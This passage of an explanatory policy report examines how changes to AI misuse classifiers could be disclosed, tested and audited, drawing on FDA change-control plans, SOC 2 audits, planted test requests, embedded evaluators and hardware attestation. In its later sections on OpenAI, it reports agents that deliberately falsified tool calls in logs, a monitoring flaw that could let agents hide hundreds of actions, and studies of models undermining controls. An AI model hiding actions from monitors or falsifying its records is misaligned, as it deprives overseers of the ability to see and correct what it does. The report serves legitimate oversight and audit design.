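The code would still be self-reported, but outsiders could catch some false reports. If a change-detection method such as B3IT found a lasting shift while the code stayed the same, the company would need to explain the mismatch.

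A code this specific could also invade users' privacy. Companies apply stricter controls to accounts they consider higher risk, so a user who shares a response could reveal that the company suspects them. A real attacker would also learn from the code that the company had noticed them. The company could avoid both problems by giving every account the same code and listing the stricter settings as a possible variant. But then a researcher whose account moved to the stricter settings halfway through a test wouldn't know that the settings had changed.

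### The same test before and after

The company has to test the old and new versions of the classifier on the same examples and keep those examples hidden from the classifier's developers. Suppose the set contains 2,000 harmful requests, of which the old version catches 1,900 (95.0%) and the new one 1,884 (94.2%). If these results came from two different sets of that size, the 0.8-point gap could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points.

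Testing both versions on the same requests gives a much clearer answer, because the company can count the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the new version misses 26 requests that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, the 36 disagreements would split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The record should include both counts, which take almost no extra work to produce.

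A company that uses one test for years will probably end up tuning its classifier to that test. This can happen even if the developers never see the examples, because they keep the versions that score well. Abraham and Bucknall expect this problem with any system of thresholds. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished test prompts, but acknowledge that neither would eliminate the problem.

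Rotation also makes results harder to compare over time. If recall falls when a new test set arrives, readers can't tell whether the classifier got worse or the test got harder. The company can mostly solve this by running both sets on the same classifier version when it switches. If that version's recall is 94% on the old set and 89% on the new one, the five-point difference comes from the test. But even a new set will lag behind what attackers are currently sending.

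### Coverage and exemptions

Recall describes only the traffic a control screens. If a classifier with 95% recall screens 90% of requests, and harmful requests are spread evenly, it catches 85.5% of the harmful ones. Attackers who find the unscreened 10% could quickly lower that figure.

The record should describe the exemptions as well as give a percentage. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for about eleven months, and no test of the classifiers themselves would have revealed this. A percentage might not reveal it either, because even 133 million exchanges could round to zero as a share of a large company's traffic.

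Measuring coverage shouldn't require storing more conversations. The company only has to count the conversations the monitor ran on, so it can include customers with zero-data-retention agreements without keeping what they wrote. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to publishing test sets built from real conversations. The company can publish counts from such a set, but then readers can't check whether the examples were labelled correctly.

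Publishing exemptions could also help attackers. They would learn little from an overall recall figure, since they can find out by trying that some attempts get through, but the name of an unmonitored product would be much more useful to them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the exempt share immediately and name the exemption once the company has closed it, or after 90 days if it is still open. Without the deadline, a company could keep an exemption secret by never closing it.

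For up to three months, customers would know that a gap existed but not whether it affected them. The delay also does little to protect exemptions that a company intends to keep, because attackers will eventually learn about them. OpenAI already discloses that its live agent monitor doesn't run on Chat Completions, so it evidently considers some permanent gaps safe enough to publish.

### A sample entry

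The entry below is invented. It describes a classifier update at a company that wanted to block fewer harmless biology questions.

| Field | Entry | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Date live | 3 March 2027 on the company's own apps and API; 17 March on cloud platforms | Every customer got the change on the same day |
| Component | Biology classifier: version 13 replaces version 12 | The main model changed |
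| Left unchanged | Model weights, system prompt, fallback model, other classifiers | The company changed several parts at once |
| Configuration | c-7f31 before, c-82b0 after | A test from February describes the new system |
| Reason | Too many blocked questions about lab results | Blocks fell because attacks fell |
| Written policy | No change | The false positive rate fell because the company redefined "harmless" |
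| Threshold | Raised; both values withheld | Better training alone explains the result |
| Test set | Sealed set B4, used for both versions: 2,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless requests; third use | The new version had an easier test |
| Recall | 95.0% before, 94.2% after (26 newly missed, 10 newly caught); 96.1% at launch | The update had no cost, or this small step is the whole decline |
| False positive rate | 0.50% before, 0.20% after | The company gave up recall for nothing |
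| Recall on disguised requests | 88% before, 85% after, on 400 known jailbreaks | Recall on plainly worded requests also applies to jailbreaks |
| Coverage | 97% of requests. Exempt: vetted life scientists (2%) and one business product (1%), name withheld until 1 June | The recall figure applies to all traffic |
| Checked by | Company staff only | An outsider confirmed the figures |

The entry lists both a 60% fall in false positives and a rise in misses from 100 to 116 in the 2,000 harmful requests, an increase of 16%. The classifier missed 78 at launch, so misses have risen by almost half since then. A company press release about this update would naturally lead with the fall in false positives, but readers need both figures to judge whether the update is a good trade.

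The company keeps the threshold, training data and test prompts to itself. It could reasonably call these trade secrets, and an outsider doesn't need them to see whether the control got worse. Error rates are more contentious because customers and competitors will compare them, so a company may prefer to publish ranges. Those ranges have to be narrow, because with ranges of five percentage points, recall could fall from 94.9% to 90.1% and stay in the same range, even though misses would nearly double. If the company alone decides what is secret, an outsider can't tell whether an omission is legitimate or just convenient for the company.

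### Three triggers for disclosure

A full entry for every change could produce far more than anybody would read. A service with ten components, each changed twice a month, would generate 240 entries a year. Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different kinds of change. Their three triggers would replace vague legal terms such as "material change":

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
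|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability appears | Fully re-evaluate the system under the EU's AI Act, which could also lead to a review of its legal classification |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
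| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The paper describes its numerical thresholds as illustrative, and doesn't try to settle which behaviours matter or how to calibrate the limits for drift. It also predicts that companies will resist parts of the proposal, which would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and make it harder to change products quietly.

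The component trigger would cover Anthropic's August rebuild of the biology classifier, which the American state laws probably don't cover. A company couldn't avoid the trigger by calling a change minor, because it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Any rule based on it should explicitly count a new threshold as a changed classifier, since a threshold change is the easiest edit to leave out.

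The drift trigger could catch unintended changes, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Drift tests are less useful for safety classifiers, which rarely affect ordinary prompts, so the fixed safety tests under the capability trigger would have to cover the classifiers.

A company could still avoid the capability trigger by making many small changes, each below the threshold. Measuring each version against the last fully evaluated one would close this loophole.

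The company could also keep the number of notices manageable by logging every change in a machine-readable file and issuing a separate notice only when recall, false positives or coverage changed by more than a set amount. Researchers could monitor the file with software, while most people read only the notices. Only two of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had a machine-readable changelog. Somebody outside the company would still have to run the software for years and follow up on the changes it flagged.

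### A safe harbour for testers

Outsiders also need permission to test what the company publishes, and current terms of service may not give it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for third parties who benchmark a system in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to be open about their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a fixed period. The proposal has precedents in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower protection.

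If testers had to notify the company before collecting their data, the company could prepare for them, so the notice should come afterwards. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditors.

The safe harbour would also need to cover account enforcement. A researcher has to send harmful requests to measure recall, and a company that couldn't take legal action over them could still close the researcher's account. But attackers would pose as researchers if that protected their accounts. Registering researchers would help to keep attackers out, though a company that knew which accounts belonged to testers could treat those accounts differently. An independent body could hold the register, but the company would then need a way to check whether a suspicious account was on it.

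### Getting changes approved in advance

Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The closest comparison is medical devices that use AI, because their makers also want to keep retraining them after release. In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

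The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the results that a new version must achieve.
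- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and the combined effect of all of them.

In the protocol, the manufacturer also commits to record any change that fails its test and leave it out of the product. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the August 2025 edition of the guidance still has rules on when one is needed.

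*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

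Most of this would work for safety classifiers. A company could commit in advance to a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, and not release any version that failed to meet them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will test that a gain in sensitivity doesn't cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. Anthropic did not publish comparable results for both measures when it announced Fable 5's new classifiers. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one, which would expose a gradual decline. It also recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, with trade secrets removed.

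However, the legal condition for these plans is a poor fit for controls that attackers adapt to. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". Diagnostic software can meet this condition because a lung disease doesn't change to avoid detection. But a jailbreak classifier's recall might fall from excellent to poor within a month as attackers find ways around it, so leaving it alone can be more dangerous than updating it.

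The plans also cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies as a limitation for innovative medical AI. An AI company can predict that it will retrain its classifier on new jailbreaks, but not what those jailbreaks will look like or whether stopping them will require a different kind of control.

A version for AI companies would therefore need a separate emergency route. Routine changes, such as retraining on new examples or moving a threshold within an agreed range, would have to pass the agreed tests before release. A company under attack could tighten a control immediately and publish the test results within, say, two weeks. Anthropic's June cyber classifier could have used the emergency route. Its August biology classifier, which loosened a control after several weeks of work, could have waited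 for the routine tests. The tests would also need to include new attacks regularly, because otherwise a classifier could keep passing by blocking only last year's jailbreaks.

Enforcement is harder to copy. A device that departs from its authorised plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" legally, and the FDA can respond by, for example, seizing it or seeking an injunction. None of the three state laws on advanced AI has a similar approval step for classifiers. The EU's AI Act has an exception for changes that a provider defined during its first conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the Act's requirements), but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be.

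An AI company could adopt a change plan voluntarily, but it would then choose its own pass mark. If a large developer included the plan in the framework that California requires it to publish, it would at least have a legal duty to follow the plan.

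## Who could check what cannot be published?

An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine a company's thresholds, alert logs and test prompts, and publish only the conclusions. Accountants already examine cloud companies this way. The same method would suit misuse classifiers fairly well, though no AI developer appears to have published such an audit of one.

### One date or a whole period

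SOC 2 is an American accounting standard for examining how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the company's controls were well designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three months to a year.

Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, which shows why the period an audit covers matters. A Type I auditor who read the design documents during those months might have found nothing wrong with them. A Type II auditor who asked for alert logs from every product would probably have noticed that some products had none.

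Auditors could do a Type II examination of a misuse classifier. They use the word "exception" for a case in which a control didn't work as described.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | Example of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Change approvals | Gets the full list of changes from the deployment software and looks for an approval before each one | An engineer lowered a threshold on Sunday and got approval on Tuesday |
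| Test results | Confirms that each version passed its tests before release, and reruns some tests on archived versions | Staff tested version 13 only on harmless requests |
| Alert logs | Checks that every product produces alerts, and follows a sample from flag to decision | One product had no alerts for three weeks |
| Response times | Compares the time from alert to action with the company's own limit | Four of 60 urgent alerts waited too long |
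| Exemptions | Checks who allowed each one, why, and when it ends | A temporary exemption for a test never ended |

The auditor should take the list of changes from the deployment software rather than from staff, who may forget to record a change.

A small random sample is enough for most of these checks. If one urgent alert in twenty were late, the chance that 60 randomly chosen alerts were all on time would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. So an auditor who finds no late alerts among 60 can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty are late.

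But a company could pass all five checks with a bad classifier. If it promises only to test every version before release, a version with 60% recall would pass as long as somebody had tested it and signed the form. The usual SOC 2 criteria cover areas such as security, availability and privacy, and set no minimum recall. Anthropic (2025) also reports a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but that standard sets no minimum recall either.

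A review therefore has to examine results as well as procedures. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call this combination assurance, and reserve "audit" for checks on outcomes, which usually come after deployment. They describe process and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete signals" of a system's quality. They tried their framework on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the framework. Neither tool is a filter that people constantly try to defeat, so the trials are limited evidence that the framework would work for a misuse classifier.

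### Finding harm that nobody flagged

Late alerts are easy to sample because every alert leaves a record, but missed harmful requests are much harder to find. The invented service described earlier misses five a day among nearly ten million unflagged requests, so an auditor reading at random would find about one for every two million read. At thirty seconds per request, that would take more than eight years of full-time work. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor would have to read about 4.5 million of that day's requests.

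A language model could read the requests much faster, but it would make mistakes too. If it flagged one in every thousand harmless requests, the auditor would get about 2,000 false alarms for each harmful request the classifier had missed. It might also miss requests disguised in the same ways that get past the classifier.

The practical solution is to plant test requests. The auditor writes requests that the policy clearly forbids, sends them through the real product from ordinary-looking accounts, and counts how many the controls catch. Suppose the auditor wants to find out whether recall has fallen from 95% in one period to 90% in the next. The usual approximation for the number of test requests in each period is

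*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430*

The 1.96 means that an unchanged classifier appears to have changed in only 5% of comparisons. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The second bracket represents the random variation in the two results.

Over a quarter, 430 requests is about five a day, which is very manageable. Smaller declines need far more:

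| Recall falls from 95% to | Test requests needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 430 |
| 93% | about 2,200 |
| 94% | about 8,100 |

An audit of ordinary size would therefore catch a serious failure but could easily miss slow drift. Reusing the same requests would reduce the number needed, as in the earlier before-and-after comparison. However, once a live system has flagged a request, the company has a copy and may train on it.

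A control that is switched off is much easier to detect. A running classifier with 95% recall would have about a one in three million chance of missing all five of a day's planted requests. The auditor would therefore know within a day that the control was off, but only for the products that received planted requests, so a complete list of products and internal platforms is at least as important as the number of planted requests.

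An auditor who plants harmful requests needs many accounts, because safeguards get stricter for accounts that keep sending them. A few people at the company have to know which accounts are the auditor's to prevent bans or reports to the police, but the staff who run the classifier shouldn't be among them. But planted requests that trigger alerts let the auditor measure how long the company takes to respond, which an offline test can't do.

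### Internal auditors

A company's own internal auditors could do this work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that AI developers already get security certifications such as SOC 2, but find little evidence that current assurance covers organisational controls or compliance with the companies' safety frameworks. They propose an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, which approves its work plan. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades.

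The proposal distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. A misuse classifier needs the first two. Checking whether it blocks harmful output under attack is a model audit, the most expensive kind and the one whose results go out of date fastest. Checking logs, monitoring and incident response is a system audit, which takes less specialised expertise and stays valid longer.

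Gomez and colleagues compare annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits. They report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three releases, and probably after many more classifier changes. Continuous checks, such as a few planted requests every day, would suit a classifier better.

Internal auditors could in principle see everything, including code, logs and infrastructure. To limit leaks, the company could give them access in tiers, only for a fixed time, or only in a secure room. It could also pair an internal head of audit with outside specialists, who would see less of the most sensitive material.

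The company pays for all of this, and the findings go to the board, so the public may never see them. Gomez and colleagues also cite doubts, from an earlier analysis, that auditors could stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. An internal team is probably the best option for finding faults quickly, but it can do little to convince people who already distrust the company.

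### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an agreement with the consulting firm. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

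Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year.

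On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. One of their minimum conditions is that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture seems clearly to fail this condition, so a favourable report from it should count for less than one from an organisation with no such business. Its tests could still be good, and a large consulting firm may know more than a small nonprofit about how businesses use AI.

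METR has much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has started work with employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed.

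Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is in it.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Accenture, so Accenture did not yet have all the access announced in September.

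When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it was still in talks with METR, which was to use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

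According to Clubic, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR's access also excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Excluding customer data protects users but limits any audit of a classifier. An evaluator who can't read customers' conversations can't sample real traffic for missed harm or judge whether most real alerts were correct. Planted requests avoid this problem because the auditor wrote them. METR could also check change approvals and response times without reading what customers wrote.

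### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's first trial came closest to an audit of an operational control, though the control was internal. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring of OpenAI's own agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They could see code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

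OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. They assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July and didn't verify OpenAI's statement that it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards. Their assessment was closer to a Type I audit in accounting, although they tested the system as well as its design. A Type II auditor would also have returned to check the patches and searched the logs for agents that had used the flaws while they were open.

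OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the resources they may get, depending on the task, including source code, unreleased models, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a clear improvement on the summer trial.

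But the access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is backing away from the September pledge. The assignments ITPro lists focus on whether models are aligned and whether monitoring would catch them if they weren't. None covers how well ChatGPT's classifiers catch misuse by customers.

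### METR's access to the Hugging Face logs

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can establish in a few days with a company's cooperation, and how much the company still decides. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked on seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July.

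METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, but it could ask for data. It first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this selection left gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the agents' main message board. To check whether this set was nearly complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that had sent it. It concluded that agents in its data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

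Auditors call this a completeness test, and it would work just as well for a classifier. An auditor could pick planted requests at random and look for each one in the alert log. Any missing alerts would reveal a gap that reviewing the log alone could not.

The logs also have to be reliable. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, though every case it found was a small experiment. An auditor of agent monitoring should therefore use logs that the agents can't write to.

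The transcripts also contained far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis, but admits that it might have missed this.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, which it needed for the analysis. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The two sides negotiated wording for the redactions, and METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Any evaluator who needs the company's permission to come back will feel the same pressure.

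OpenAI claims that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, and METR says in a footnote that the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR's investigators had the relevant records, but testing the safeguards' effectiveness was outside the agreed scope. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

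The terms of the four arrangements differ considerably:

| | Internal audit (proposed) | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | METR on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, in tiers | Employee-like as announced, more limited in October | Employee-like, with three exclusions | Data supplied by OpenAI, plus interviews |
| Independence | Reports to the board | Business partner | Nonprofit chosen by the company | Nonprofit chosen by the company |
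| Who pays | The company | Anthropic | METR | METR, with free API credits |
| Right to publish | Normally none | Limited in October | Yes, with redactions it can dispute | Yes, with redactions |
| Time covered | A period, if audits are frequent | A period, as planned | A period | 18 days, after the event |

Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI and AISI have also had repeated access to its systems, at various stages of development. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which may add a legal duty, but for now every arrangement in the table depends on the company's consent.

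### Signed proof of what is running

An auditor can't watch every server, and a company could change a classifier the day after the auditor leaves. Hardware attestation can help. As software loads, a security chip in the server calculates a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip can then check which software the server started.

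Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It works roughly like this:

1. Apple adds the measurement of each production software release to a public transparency log. The log is append-only, so Apple can't remove or alter an old entry without leaving evidence.
2. Apple publishes the software itself, so that researchers can inspect it and run it on their own computers.
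3. Before a phone sends a request, it gets signed measurements from the servers and checks that they match entries in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

Apple built this system to protect privacy. If Apple secretly installed software that kept users' requests, phones would not send anything to it unless the software and its measurement were in the log for researchers to find.

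Attestation proves which software ran, but not that the software is safe. A classifier that misses half of all harmful requests would still pass attestation. In Apple's system, researchers have to find flaws by reading and testing the published code. An AI company wouldn't want to publish its classifiers, because attackers could practise on them until they found a way through.

Like any content hash, the measurement also covers only what the company includes in it. It would not cover a blocking threshold that the server loads from a separate settings file after startup, or a classifier that runs on another machine, unless the company measured those too.

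Another difficulty is that the company outsiders want to check owns the servers. Researchers with physical access to some kinds of trusted hardware have extracted signing keys from it, and an AI company has physical access to its own machines. Apple also designs the chips in its servers, so its users still have to trust Apple to some extent.

The incentives also differ. An iPhone user wants privacy, so the phone won't connect to a server that fails the check. A person who wants help with a weapon would prefer a server without a classifier and wouldn't report finding one. Checks by honest customers therefore can't show that the controls cover everyone. To show that, someone with inside access would need a full list of the company's servers and would have to confirm that each one ran an approved configuration throughout the period.

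Customers could check an unpublished configuration through an auditor and hardware attestation together, though neither is enough alone. The auditor would test the configuration privately, with planted requests and sealed test sets, and publish a signed statement of its measurement and recall. The hardware would show that a server was running the configuration with that measurement. If the company then changed a threshold, customers would see a new measurement with no auditor's statement and would know that the published recall no longer described the system answering them.
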